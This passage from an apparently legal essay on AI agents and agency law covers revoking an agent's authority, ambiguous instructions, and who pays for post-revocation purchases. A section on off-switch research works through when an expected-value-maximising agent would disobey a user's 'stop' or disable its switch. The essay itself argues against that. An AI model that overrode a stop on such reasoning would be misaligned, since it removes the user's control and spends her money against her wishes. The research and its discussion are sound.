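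This reasoning could excuse too much if applied to AI agents. A provider might connect its agent only to booking sites that pay commissions, and the agent could then choose the best offer on those sites solely in the user's interest. Each choice would count as made for her, even though the provider had excluded the $1,390 trip before she made her request. If the duty of loyalty applied to the provider, it would cover that earlier decision, and § 8.06 would at least require the provider to disclose it.

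Because ulterior motives are easy to deny, Tschantz and colleagues see a case for banning conflicts of interest outright, even if this causes some inefficiency. They expect that many hospitals would stop doctors from referring patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion. A provider could likewise refuse commissions and charge the user a flat fee for each booking.

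## Does an explicit revocation override authority implied by context?

Between principal and agent, an explicit revocation almost always overrides authority implied by context. If the Lisbon user tells her agent to stop, the agent may not carry on with the booking on the grounds that the trip still needs a hotel, that assistants usually finish a booking they have begun, or that she has approved similar bookings before. Those facts were evidence that she wanted the room, and she has now said that she doesn't. Most of the difficulty is in working out what a particular "stop" covers.

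### How a revocation works

Under § 3.10 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, a principal revokes actual authority "by a manifestation to the agent". A text message or a click on a stop button is enough. The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. If the agent pays for the flights at 2.59 and the user's message reaches it at 3.00, it had authority to pay, so the user has bought the flights, but from 3.00 the agent may not pay for the hotel.

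The rule applies "notwithstanding any agreement between principal and agent", so a contract can make revocation expensive but cannot prevent it. The rule is the same in English law. In the UK Supreme Court's *Bailey and another v Angove's PTY Limited* (2016), Lord Sumption explained that a principal can revoke authority even if the contract calls it irrevocable, though the agent may then claim damages. An agent can commit the principal as if the principal had agreed in person, and owes the principal loyalty in return. Courts do not force people to stay in such a relationship. A user who has signed up for a year and leaves in March may therefore owe the provider nine more months of fees, but the provider's program has to stop booking.

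An explicit revocation overrides authority implied by context because § 2.02, as reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, lets the agent rely on context only "in the absence of any meaning known to the agent". Custom is evidence of what people in the user's position generally want, so the user's direct statement is much better evidence of what she wants. For example, an employer's request for a window seat doesn't conflict with her assistant's knowledge that most travellers prefer the aisle.

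Context from before a revocation cannot outweigh it, but the principal's later conduct may amount to fresh permission. Suppose that in March the user forbids her agent to move meetings. In May she asks it to move one and thanks it, then does the same several more times. By July the agent could reasonably think that the ban has lapsed. It could not instead ignore the ban and treat her silence as permission, because each move would breach its duty under § 8.09 to follow her lawful instructions.

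### Second thoughts at two in the morning

A person's earlier statement can be a better guide to what she wants than her latest one. Suppose that in January, after weeks of thought, the user writes, "Book Lisbon when fares drop. I'll get nervous about the talk and tell you not to. Ignore me." At two in the morning in March, she writes, "Don't book it." Because she predicted the second message and said to ignore it, an agent that obeys it appears to put a passing mood ahead of her considered judgement.

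DeMott defends following the principal's present wishes, because an agent that chose between what the user wanted in January and what she wants in March would be deciding when she knew best. The agent can also seldom tell whether she has lost her nerve or learned something new. She may have learned that evening that her father is ill, and if the agent has orders to ignore her, she cannot correct its mistake.

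The objection still has some force, because people can sensibly want to bind themselves. The law lets them do so by other means. The user could buy a non-refundable ticket in January, which commits her immediately. Under § 3.08, a principal who may lose the capacity to decide can give an agent written authority that survives the loss. But a competent principal cannot give an ordinary agent authority that she cannot revoke. The agent may remind her of what she wrote in January and ask whether she is sure, as long as it books nothing while it waits.

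### Powers that secure a debt

A lender may need a power that the borrower cannot cancel. Section 3.12 calls this a power given as security. It looks like authority, but its creator grants it to protect the holder or someone else, typically by securing a debt, and the creator cannot revoke it unless the parties agree otherwise.

The classic American case is *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1823. In January 1820 Lewis Rousmanier borrowed $1,450 from Hunt and gave him a power of attorney to sell three-quarters of a ship, the *Nereus*, if Rousmanier did not repay. In March he borrowed another $700 and gave Hunt a similar power over his interest in a second ship, the *Industry*. Both ships were at sea, and a lawyer had advised that a power of attorney would be as secure as a mortgage and less trouble. Rousmanier died insolvent in May, having repaid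 $200. When the ships returned, Hunt tried to sell Rousmanier's interest in them, and the administrators of the estate forbade it.

Chief Justice Marshall, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, began with the general rule that one person's power to act for another ends when "this permission, is withdrawn". Rousmanier could not have revoked these powers while he lived, because they secured a loan. They nevertheless ended at his death, since Hunt had to sell in Rousmanier's name and nobody can convey property in the name of a dead man. A power survives its creator only if it is "coupled with an interest", which Marshall took to mean an interest in the ship itself. Hunt had an interest only in the money that a sale would bring. The Court applied this distinction to land in *Taylor v. Burns* (1906), holding that an agreement to let someone sell property at a set price was a revocable power.

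The modern Restatement's rule is more favorable to lenders. Under § 3.13, a power given as security survives its creator's death if the duty it secures also survives. Rousmanier's debt survived his death, so Hunt could probably have sold the ships under this rule.

*Bailey* shows how narrow the exception remains. Angove's, an Australian winemaker, sold its products in Britain through D&D Wines, which collected the price from customers. D&D went into administration, a form of insolvency, in April 2012, when customers still owed A$874,928.81. Two days later Angove's withdrew D&D's authority to collect. The liquidators argued that D&D needed to keep that authority so it could deduct its commission from the payments.

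The UK Supreme Court rejected the argument. In English law, authority is irrevocable only if the parties agree that it is and intend it to secure an interest of the agent's own, such as a debt. A court may infer the agreement. An agent's wish to keep working and earn commission is not such an interest. A debt for commission already earned can be, if the parties meant the authority to secure it, but the contract between Angove's and D&D showed no such intention and let either side end the agreement if the other became insolvent. English law is stricter than the Restatement in requiring an agreement that the power be irrevocable, since § 3.10(2) makes a security power irrevocable by default.

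An ordinary AI agent holds no power of this kind. The program cannot own a ship or lend money. Its provider can, but an interest in subscription fees or in commissions on future bookings is the sort that failed in *Bailey*. Terms stating that the authority the user grants is "irrevocable until the task is complete" would not help the provider, because they would meet the first English condition but not the second. The position could differ if the provider had advanced the $780 for her flights and she had given it a power to charge her card as security for that debt. The provider might then still be able to recover the $780 after she said "stop", but the agent would no longer have authority to book the hotel.

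### A sign on the door and a card in a purse

Courts have also had to decide outside agency law whether explicit words override permission implied by custom. In *United States v. Carloss* (2016), officers in Oklahoma went to a house to speak to a man they suspected of drug and gun offences. The property had several "No Trespassing" signs, including one on the front door. The officers knocked anyway, relying on the Supreme Court's recognition in *Jardines* of a customary licence to approach a front door.

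Two of the three federal appeals judges found no violation. Judge Ebel thought a reasonable officer would not have understood the signs to forbid knocking and asking for a conversation. Chief Judge Tymkovich agreed with the result in a separate opinion. Judge Gorsuch, who has since joined the Supreme Court, dissented. A customary licence lasts only until the householder withdraws it, and he thought these signs were enough to withdraw it.

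The judges disagreed mainly about what the signs meant. Ordinary experience gives Ebel's reading some support, because people who put up such signs to keep out hunters and loiterers still expect the postman. But his reading also means that if a custom is strong enough, a court can always say the householder's explicit refusal did not cover it. Gorsuch objects that the householder may then have no practical way to say no.

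An AI agent could reason the same way. If a user tells it "don't contact anyone on my behalf", it might decide that she must have meant friends and colleagues, since assistants always contact hotels. That may be what she meant, but the agent can ask her without contacting anyone else. The officers could hardly have asked the occupant what the signs meant without going to the door, so the agent has less excuse than they did for a narrow reading.

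*Malette v. Shulman* (Ontario Court of Appeal, 1990) tests the rule in a case where the patient could not be asked. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency because the law presumes she would consent. Georgette Malette arrived at a hospital unconscious after a car accident. A nurse found a signed card in Malette's purse stating that she was a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood transfusions under any circumstances. Dr Shulman believed she would die without blood and gave her a transfusion. She recovered and sued him for battery, and the appeal court upheld an award of $20,000.

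The presumption of consent applies when nobody knows the patient's wishes, but Malette's card had made hers known. Shulman worried that she might have changed her mind since signing the undated card. The court did not accept that this possibility allowed a doctor to set aside a clear refusal. The card thus prevailed over a strong presumption about what almost anyone would want. This is consistent with the rule about present wishes, since Malette had expressed no later wish.

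Her case was about her body, which the law protects more strongly than a hotel booking, and the card was unusually specific, but the reasoning also applies to standing instructions. Six months ago the user told her agent never to send her passport number by email. The Lisbon hotel now asks for it by email and threatens to release the room, while she is on a plane and can't be reached. Most travellers would probably send the number, but the agent knows that this user has forbidden it. It may look for another route, such as the hotel's secure form if there is one, but if it finds none, it has to let the room go.

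### A ban on one kind of act

Most revocations are partial. A user who says "don't use my miles" still wants the agent to book the trip, but to pay for it another way. The agent loses any authority to spend miles that it might have inferred and keeps the rest of its authority.

A partial ban can conflict with the purpose test. If fares rise until the agent can stay within $1,500 only by using miles, using them becomes necessary to the booking. But the agent may rely on necessity to infer what the principal wants only when she hasn't said, and here she has banned using miles. The agent must report that it can't make the booking on those terms. It would make no difference that she gave the main instruction in January and the ban in February, or that she cares far more about the conference than the miles. She may lift the ban when she hears the price.

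Bans need interpretation just as permissions do, and an agent can read them too narrowly or too broadly. If a principal tells her agent "Don't touch my calendar", it plainly may not move a meeting. It also should not email a colleague to ask him to move the meeting, because that would follow her literal words but produce the change she was trying to prevent. It is less clear whether the agent may look at the calendar. An agent that cannot look may book a flight that clashes with a meeting, but she may have given the instruction because the calendar contains medical appointments. If the agent already knows when she is free, it has no need to look, but otherwise it should ask her.

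### "Hold off"

Suppose the user writes "hold off on the hotel". She may want to share a flat with a colleague, wait for a lower price or cancel the trip. A reasonable agent would not pay for the room in any of these cases, so it can hold off without knowing which is right.

An ambiguous revocation suspends any act it might cover until the agent has asked the principal about it. An agent can hardly claim the reasonable belief that § 2.01 requires when the principal's message may well mean "no". The agent may still carry out unrelated acts, such as choosing her seat on a flight she has already bought, unless something suggests that the flight is in doubt too.

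Waiting is only safe if nothing happens in the meantime. If the hotel keeps the room until six and no other room is left in the city, an agent that waits until seven has in effect chosen to cancel. The agent should tell her about the deadline when it asks. If six o'clock comes without an answer, it should let the room go, because she told it to hold off and never told it to pay if it couldn't reach her. She may be annoyed, but she would have more reason to complain if the agent had paid after being told to hold off.

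A principal may pause a task until a condition is met. If she says "Hold off until I've talked to my manager", the agent is not authorised to resume as soon as the meeting disappears from her calendar, since she was presumably waiting to learn what the manager would decide. An agent that sees an email from the manager approving the trip has much better grounds to resume, though a short question is still worthwhile before a non-refundable purchase.

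### When nobody says stop

Context can also end authority. Under § 3.09, actual authority ends when circumstances arise from which the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent". If the user's inbox shows that she has just bought her own ticket to Lisbon for the same dates, the agent should not buy another, even though she never withdrew the instruction.

Authority can also end without a message from the principal, and Section 3.06 lists her death and her loss of capacity among the ways this happens. Marshall had treated death as ending a power by its nature, but under § 3.07 the agent's authority lasts until it has notice that the principal has died. That reduces the risk for an honest agent, but it creates a problem when software keeps paying a dead principal's subscriptions because nobody has notified it of her death. The provider may be the only party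 able to supply that notice.

Context can therefore withdraw a permission without a word from the principal, but it can't restore one that she has explicitly revoked. This difference is defensible. An agent that stops because circumstances suggest she no longer wants the booking usually just delays it, whereas one that decides her "stop" no longer applies spends her money against her last instruction. Where delay is the greater danger, as with medicine that is about to run out, she can resume the task with a single message, and the agent should press her for one.

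### Two principals who disagree

Section 3.16 does not specify what happens if only one of two principals revokes the agent's authority. Suppose the Lisbon user and her colleague ask an agent to book their shared flat, and then she says "stop" and he says "go ahead".

The agent can commit her only if she agrees, and he cannot agree for her unless she has let him. The agent must stop acting for her. It may continue for him if the task can be divided, for instance by booking him his own room, but only if he wants that. Paying the full price of a flat for two is a different purchase from the one he approved, because he expected to pay half. If they promised each other to share, she may owe him compensation, but that promise doesn't give the agent power to sign her up.

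Under § 8.09, an agent must also follow lawful instructions from people the principal has designated, who are easily mistaken for second principals. If a user has told the agent to take spending instructions from her manager, it must stop when he says so. If she then says "carry on, I'll pay for it myself", the agent may resume using her own card, because she made the designation and can change it. If the card is the company's, the company is probably a principal too, and she can't restore the company's permission. An email from a stranger who claims to be her manager has no effect on the agent's authority, though the agent may reasonably pause until it has checked with her.

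### "Stop" with the flight paid for

The hardest moment in the Lisbon booking comes when the user writes "stop" after the agent has paid $780 for non-refundable flights and while it is holding a hotel room for $540. Unless someone releases the room before midnight, the hotel will charge her card and she won't be able to get the money back.

If the agent did nothing after the user told it to stop, the charge would go through. The agent needs some authority to act after that point, and the instruction to stop can supply it. An instruction to end a task implies authority to do whatever is necessary or incidental to ending it, just as the first instruction implied authority to do what was necessary for the booking. The agent's objective is now to leave the user no further committed than she was when she told it to stop.

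| Step | After "stop" | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Telling her what it has paid for, what it is holding and when the charge falls due | Do it at once | She can't decide without this |
| Paying for the hotel | Don't | It continues the task she ended |
| Releasing the room | Ask, then release before midnight if she does not answer | Otherwise she spends another $540 |
| Cancelling the flights | Ask and wait | She may still want to travel, and cancelling could cost her the tickets |

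Releasing the room is part of stopping, but cancelling the flights is not, even though both seem to undo the booking. If she still means to go and has decided to find her own hotel, cancelling the flights would be a serious mistake. Releasing the room might also disappoint her, but "stop" in the middle of a purchase most likely means that she doesn't want to spend any more.

An agent could abuse this residual authority by claiming that it had to finish the booking in order to stop cleanly, an excuse that could cover almost anything. To guard against this, the agent can check whether the step would make sense if the principal had given up the original objective entirely. Releasing the hotel room would, but paying for it would not. If the agent has deleted a calendar entry and not yet created its replacement, it should restore the old entry, since completing the move would carry out the change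 the principal has just stopped. If the old slot is gone, it should tell her and let her decide what to do next. Outsiders such as the hotel may still have claims after a revocation, but those claims do not expand what she has permitted the agent to do.

### When the agent thinks she is wrong

The agent might understand the user's instruction to stop and still believe that the user is making a mistake. Computer scientists have studied whether a system that is trying to help someone should obey in that case.

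*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose first that she never errs, so she allows the act if it is good for her and switches the robot off if it is bad. The robot then never does better by bypassing her, however confident it is, because her decision, unlike an accidental power cut, is evidence of whether the act is good for her.

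Because people make mistakes, an agent's confidence affects whether it should obey an instruction to stop. Suppose that continuing a task is worth either +10 or −30 to the user, and that she judges correctly 90 percent of the time in either case. Before hearing from her, the agent puts the chance of +10 at 0.7. The probability of a mistaken stop is then 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the probability of a correct one is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Once she says "stop", the chance that continuing is good falls to 0.07/0.34, or about 0.21. The expected value of continuing is now 0.206 × 10 − 0.794 × 30, or about −21.8, so the agent obeys.

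| Agent's initial chance of +10 | Acting without waiting | Letting her decide | Continuing after a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −2 | 5.4 | −21.8 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 7.8 | −10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 8.9 | 6.7 |

In the last row, the agent puts the probability that her stop is a mistake at 11/12, so continuing still looks worthwhile, and it looks better never to have given her the choice. An agent that only maximises expected value disobeys a stop when its initial confidence is above 27/28, or about 96.4 percent. If the true chance was 0.9, the agent expects to gain 6.7 by continuing but loses 10 on average.

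Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for an agent whose beliefs about the act's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here Δ is what the agent gains by leaving the decision to the human. E[π′] measures how much more willing she becomes to let the act proceed as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the agent's best guess. Greater uncertainty raises the first term if her choices track the act's value at all. The second term is what the agent would lose if she overruled it at random. When the agent is nearly certain of the act's value, σ² is close to zero, so the first term does little to offset that loss.

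They conclude that designers should give such systems an accurate degree of uncertainty about what people want. Too much uncertainty makes an agent less useful, because an agent with no idea what its user wants can't pick anything worth proposing. Their model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. They point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, investigate for itself and then decide.

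Later work supports the point about confidence. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot has less reason to let a human switch it off when it is too sure of what she wants and knows she is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty alone may not be enough. The model also assumes that both sides know the robot's starting beliefs, which is unlikely in practice.

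### The case for disobedience, and its weak point

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue the other side. Their robot estimates what a human cares about from all the orders she has given, some of which are bad choices. They prove that the best such robot never does worse on average than one that follows every order, and that it does strictly better unless the human is perfectly rational. A hundred earlier orders can reveal a steady preference that the latest one, being noisy evidence, may not reflect. In simulations with ten possible actions per round, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

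The proof assumes that the robot's model of the human is correct. When Milli and colleagues remove some of the features the human cares about from the model, the robot becomes less obedient than it should be and can do worse than if it had followed every order. Adding irrelevant features is much less harmful, because the robot becomes more obedient and still eventually learns what the human wants.

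The Lisbon user's agent could easily have the first problem, because its model covers only fares, dates and distances. If she stops the booking because of a quarrel with the organiser, the model can't represent that reason, and her message looks like a mistake by someone who has always wanted to go. Her earlier orders make this misreading more likely, since each is further evidence that she likes conferences.

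As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues propose that a robot obey its first ten orders regardless and check how many it would have followed based on its own estimate of what the person wants. If its model includes the right features, it should agree with nearly all of them, at least under the estimation method they recommend. If it doesn't agree, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. They would like robots eventually to decide for themselves when to follow an order, but they want present systems to "err on the side of obedience".

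With the invented figures, if an agent's 0.99 is accurate, always obeying loses about 0.7 per task compared with acting on its own judgement. If the true figure is 0.9, always obeying gains 1.8. Obedience is therefore the better policy unless the agent's near-certainty is well founded more than about 71 percent of the time. An agent with a very good record could exceed that threshold, so the argument from outcomes doesn't justify obedience in every case.

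Under agency law, the principal's wishes determine what the agent may do, regardless of the agent's record. An agent that is certain of the +10 may tell the principal so and argue its case, but it has no authority to continue after she tells it to stop.

An agent may still question whether an instruction to stop came from its principal. Milli and colleagues give the example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that of a car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. Neither case shows that an agent may overrule a competent adult. Under § 3.04, a person can act as a principal only if she would have the legal capacity to do the thing herself, and a toddler lacks the capacity to hire a driver. The car should obey the parent who arranged the journey and, if the parent tells it to stop, pull over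 somewhere safe.

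## Who is bound by what an agent does after revocation?

An agent that buys something after its principal has told it to stop breaks its duty to her, but she may still have to pay the seller. According to Williston's *The Law Of Contracts*, notice from the principal ends the agency between her and the agent, but freeing her from liability to outsiders takes a further step.

Under § 3.11 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent's apparent authority can outlast her actual authority. It ends when it is "no longer reasonable for the third party" to believe that the agent still has permission. Suppose a firm dismisses its purchasing manager on Monday, and on Tuesday she orders paper from a supplier that has filled her orders for years. If the supplier hasn't heard about the dismissal, the firm has to pay. It would not have to pay if it had told the supplier on Monday evening, and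 probably not if the order had arrived a year and a half later from a private email address. Nor would it have to pay a new supplier that had only her word that she worked there, because § 2.03 requires the supplier's belief to be traceable to the principal's own manifestations.

The rule puts the risk on the firm because the firm created the appearance of authority and can end it with a letter. Otherwise, the supplier would have to telephone the firm before every delivery to check that the agent still had authority.

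Unlike someone dealing with a dismissed manager, a hotel that receives an online booking from an AI agent may think the guest typed it herself. The hotel then has no belief about an agent's authority for § 2.03 to protect, but § 2.05 may still protect it. That section makes a person liable to someone who justifiably relies on the belief that a transaction is hers, if she carelessly caused that belief or knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. A user who pressed a stop button and had every reason to expect it to work was hardly careless. But if she then sees the hotel's confirmation and ignores it while the hotel turns other guests away, she may be liable.

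### Watteau v Fenwick

In *Watteau v Fenwick*, an English case reported in 1893, the principal was liable even though the seller did not know there was one. Humble had sold his beerhouse to a firm of brewers and stayed on as manager, with his own name over the door. The brewers let him buy only bottled ale and mineral water, and supplied everything else themselves. He nevertheless bought cigars and Bovril on credit from Watteau, who thought Humble owned the place. When Watteau found out about the brewers, he sued them and won. The court held that a principal is liable for acts usually within the authority of an agent of that kind, even if the principal has forbidden them.

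The brewers had not revoked Humble's authority, but a ban on certain purchases works much like a partial revocation. The main criticism of the ruling is that Watteau relied on nothing the brewers had said or done. He gave credit to Humble alone, and the ruling gave him a second, richer debtor he had not bargained for. British Columbia's Court of Appeal declined to follow the case in 1990 for similar reasons.

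The criticism shows that apparent authority cannot explain the result. A different justification is that the brewers took the beerhouse's profits while leaving someone else's name on it. If secret limits protected them, any owner could trade through a penniless manager and disown the inconvenient debts. The Restatement keeps a version of the rule in § 2.06(2), under which an undisclosed principal may not rely on instructions that reduce the agent's authority below what a third party would reasonably expect if the principal had been disclosed.

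A user whose AI agent books hotel rooms in its provider's name might be liable to the hotel even if she had told the agent to book only flights, provided that the law treats the program or its provider as her agent and that such agents usually book hotels as well. The hotel's case is weaker if she had told the agent to stop altogether, because § 2.06(2) covers instructions that "qualify or reduce" authority and does not mention authority that has ended.

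### Prokura

German commercial law protects outsiders by fixing the scope of one kind of authority in advance. A merchant can grant an employee a power called Prokura, which the merchant must enter in the public commercial register. Under § 49 of the Commercial Code, it covers every kind of transaction involved in running a commercial business, except that selling or mortgaging land requires special permission. Under § 50, private limits on that scope have no effect against outsiders. If the merchant forbids contracts above €10,000 and the employee signs one for €50,000, the contract binds the merchant, who can claim against the employee. German courts make an exception when the outsider colludes with the employee or the abuse is obvious.

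The owner can still revoke the whole power at any time. But until the register shows the revocation, the owner generally cannot rely on it against an outsider who does not know about it. The outsider can check the register, while the supplier in the paper example has no such record to check.

A private traveller cannot grant Prokura, and software cannot hold it. The rule would also be a poor default for her. It suits a merchant who has chosen someone to run the business, but a user who asks a program to book a trip has not agreed to be liable for everything else it might buy.

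### Payments from a bank account

The hotel's claim against the user is separate from her dispute with the bank that paid it. For debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, the US rule is Regulation E. The definition of an unauthorised transfer is in *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, on the website of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), and it works in steps:

1. A transfer can be unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.
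2. If the consumer gave that person the card, code or other means of access, the transfer still does not count as unauthorised.
3. That changes once she notifies the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorised.

An official comment adds that if a consumer's family member or co-worker exceeds the authority she gave them, she is "fully liable" until she gives the notice, so telling that person to stop is not enough.

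eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits a consumer's liability to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss. If a thief takes $400, she therefore loses $50, but she loses the full $400 if a friend to whom she lent the card overspends by that amount. Reporting a theft late can raise her share to $500, and failing to report a transfer within 60 days of the statement can make her liable for later losses without that cap.

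Section 1005.6 also makes notice easy to give. The consumer can give notice by phone, and it takes effect once she has taken reasonable steps to inform the bank, even if the right employee never receives the message. If the same standard applies to withdrawing someone's access, a call to the bank's general line would be enough.

Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so a program is not a person. One solution is to treat the provider as the person to whom the user gave her card. She is then liable for the program's payments until she tells the bank that the provider may no longer make them. But if the program is her tool, the bank could argue that she initiated the transfer herself, in which case even a call to the bank would not make a later payment unauthorised. Treating the provider as the person is better where the program runs on the provider's servers,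 because an organisation other than the user is sending the payment.

Business payments and wire transfers follow another rule, article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and a payment order that passes it generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. If a company tells its agent to stop but the agent still holds valid credentials, the company may therefore have little claim against its bank for payments the agent then makes.

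### Credit cards

In credit card law, a cardholder's liability for an agent's use of the card depends first on whether the agent had authority. Section 1602 of the Truth in Lending Act defines unauthorised use as use by another person who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. Section 1643, reproduced by GovInfo, limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, and she owes nothing for such use after she has notified the issuer. If the user had any of the three kinds of authority, the limit does not apply.

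In *Martin v. American Express, Inc* (1978), Robert Martin had lent his card to a business associate named McBride in April 1975 and told him to charge no more than $500. Martin had written to American Express beforehand, asking it not to let the total exceed $1,000. By June the account stood at about $5,300. The Court of Civil Appeals of Alabama held Martin liable for all of it, because McBride's authority, "if not actual, remained apparent" after he passed the $500 limit, and no rule obliged the issuer to enforce Martin's ceiling. The judges also feared that dishonest cardholders would let friends run up bills and then claim the $50 limit on liability for unauthorized use.

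The court did not ask what any particular merchant had reason to believe. The Second Circuit did in *Towers World Airways Inc. v. PHH Aviation Systems Inc.* (1991), which is more persuasive. Towers, which leased a corporate jet, gave its chief pilot, Fred Schley, a card for fuel. An officer testified to telling Schley to use it only for Towers' own flights. Schley also charged $89,025.87 for flights carrying other clients. The federal appeals court accepted that he might have had no actual authority to do this, but found that he had apparent authority because pilots customarily held such cards, this one bore the jet's registration number, and the fuel sellers had no reason to care who the passengers were. The court left open whether lending a card for one purpose always creates apparent authority for others.

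Towers argued that the issuer had learned of the limits on Schley's authority. The court replied that a card purchase involves four parties and it was "totally unrealistic" to make the issuer pass each cardholder's restrictions on to many merchants. Towers could have taken the card back or cancelled it. Other courts had disagreed about whether notice to the issuer is enough.

The closest case to a full revocation is the Utah Supreme Court's decision in *Walker Bank & Trust Co. v. Jones* (1983). Betty Jones told her bank in November 1977 that she would no longer pay for her estranged husband's charges. The bank revoked the accounts and asked for the cards, but both spouses kept using them until March, when the balance was $2,685.70. The court held her liable for the balance because her husband's card carried his name and signature, so merchants could reasonably think he was authorised, and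 because her contract required her to return the cards to end her liability. Jones's own continued use makes her an unsympathetic test case, but the court applied the same rule to Gloria Harlan, who had asked the bank to close her account or refuse her husband further credit.

An official comment on the card rules now supports the opposite result. CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* (2018) makes a cardholder liable when someone she gave her card to exceeds the authority given, unless she has notified the creditor that the person's use of the card "is no longer authorized". This exception would have helped Jones and Harlan more than Martin, whose letter set a limit but didn't withdraw anyone's permission. A user can apparently protect herself by telling the issuer that her AI agent may no longer use the card at all, but not by telling the issuer that the agent may buy flights but not hotels.

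Under the same comments, if someone without authority orders goods by telephone or online using only the number and other details printed on the card, the cardholder owes nothing, not even $50. This rule protects her against an impostor who copies the number from a receipt. It is less likely to protect her if she gave the number to an agent, because the issuer will rely on the comment about people who exceed their authority.

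A user's conduct after a charge can also affect her position. In *DBI Architects, P.C. v. American Express Travel-Related Services Co., Inc*, reproduced by FindLaw, an accounting manager obtained a company card without permission and charged $133,254.79 in personal expenses. A federal appeals court in Washington held in 2004 that the company gave her apparent authority by repeatedly paying the statements, because the payments led American Express to think the charges were legitimate. Failing to read the statements was not enough on its own. The court distinguished payments made without notice, as can happen when a bank pays a card bill automatically. A user who tells her agent to stop and then knowingly and repeatedly pays its charges would have a weak case.

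### When software is only a tool

In the United States, the usual starting point for contracts that no human has reviewed is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which nearly every state has adopted. Minnesota's version of § 14, *325L.14 Automated Transactions* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes), allows two programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. So the Lisbon user cannot escape a booking merely because she never looked at it. But § 14 does not determine whose contract it is, or what happens if she had told the program to stop. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act.

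The UNCITRAL *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) deals with attribution more directly. UNCITRAL is the United Nations body that drafts model commercial laws for countries to enact. The UN Information Service (2024) describes this law as a framework for automation in international contracts, including the use of AI. Under article 7, a system's actions are attributed by whatever procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Nobody can avoid attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

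These rules fit the view that software is a tool. On that view, a user can be bound even after she has said "stop", because the program never had any authority for her to revoke. Its acts count as the user's own, and contract law generally judges a person's agreement by how her conduct reasonably appears to the other side. The hotel sees a complete booking with her name and card number. It could not have known that she said "stop", just as it could not have known that she pressed a cancel button that failed.

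Treating a program as the user's tool gives outsiders more protection than agency law does. A human assistant's word alone does not create apparent authority, but the program's message counts as the user's without any separate sign from her.

However, the hotel cannot hold her to the booking if it knew, or should have known, that she did not mean to make it. Article 8 of the model law applies a similar idea to actions that the user could not reasonably have expected. She can also deny that the booking was her act if an intruder took over the program, because the intruder was using it for their own ends.

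She can also argue that she had stopped using the system for that purpose. Article 7 attributes an action to the person who uses the system to carry it out, and at the time of the booking she was trying to end the task. If the program runs on the provider's servers and kept running because the provider built a faulty stop function, the provider looks more like the person operating it. But she started the task and chose the tool, and a court may regard the failed stop as another unexpected outcome. Article 7 does not settle the question. Her argument is stronger if the provider had a reason of its own to continue, such as a commission from the hotel.

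### Ten minutes after "stop"

Suppose the user's "stop" reaches the agent at 3.00, and at 3.10 the agent pays $540 by card for a non-refundable room. It had no actual authority to do this. The user doesn't want the room, and she hasn't told the hotel or her bank that she revoked the agent's authority.

| Rule | Who bears the $540 at first | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| § 3.11, if her conduct led the hotel to think the agent was authorised | The user | The hotel learns of the "stop" before 3.10 |
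| § 3.11, if the hotel had only the agent's word | The hotel | She approves the booking afterwards |
| *Watteau*, if the agent booked in its provider's name | Possibly the user | The court confines the rule to private limits and excludes full revocation |
| Prokura, if a German merchant had granted it to an employee | The merchant | The register shows the revocation, or the hotel knows of it |
| Software as a tool, including UNCITRAL's article 7 | Probably the user | The hotel should have known, or the provider was the one using the system |
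| Regulation E, if she paid by debit card | The user | She notifies the bank before 3.10 |
| US credit card rules | Probably the user | She notifies the issuer before 3.10 |

UETA § 14 is not in the table because it only confirms that the booking can be a contract. The first row is the most likely result under agency law if she had connected the agent to her own account on the hotel's website, because the hotel could then trace its belief in the agent's authority to her. A $540 room for one guest on conference dates would not arouse suspicion.

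If the card issuer refunds her and takes the money back from the hotel, the hotel may still sue her on the contract. According to the Mondaq note, merchants in practice bear the loss when a cardholder successfully disputes a purchase as not accepted or not delivered as agreed. Another law firm's article on Mondaq calls such purchases "misauthorized" because the agent and the card were genuine but the customer disputes the result. According to that article, these disputes will probably depend heavily on who can prove what, because the user, merchant, payment company and platform each hold only part of the record.

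That leaves the user's claim against the provider. According to the first Mondaq note, disputes between users and banks are largely settled, but those between users and providers remain open and will be decided case by case on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. On those criteria, her case is stronger than if her instruction had been ambiguous, because the log shows a "stop" at 3.00 and a payment at 3.10. If the provider was her agent, it exceeded its authority, and if it only sold her a service, its stop function did not work. Only the provider could have prevented the payment once she had sent the message. However, its terms of service may cap what she can recover.

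She should tell the hotel at once that she did not want the booking, while it still has time to sell the room to someone else. If she keeps the confirmation in case she decides to go after all, the hotel can argue that she has ratified the purchase.

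## Can a website withdraw the authority a user has given?

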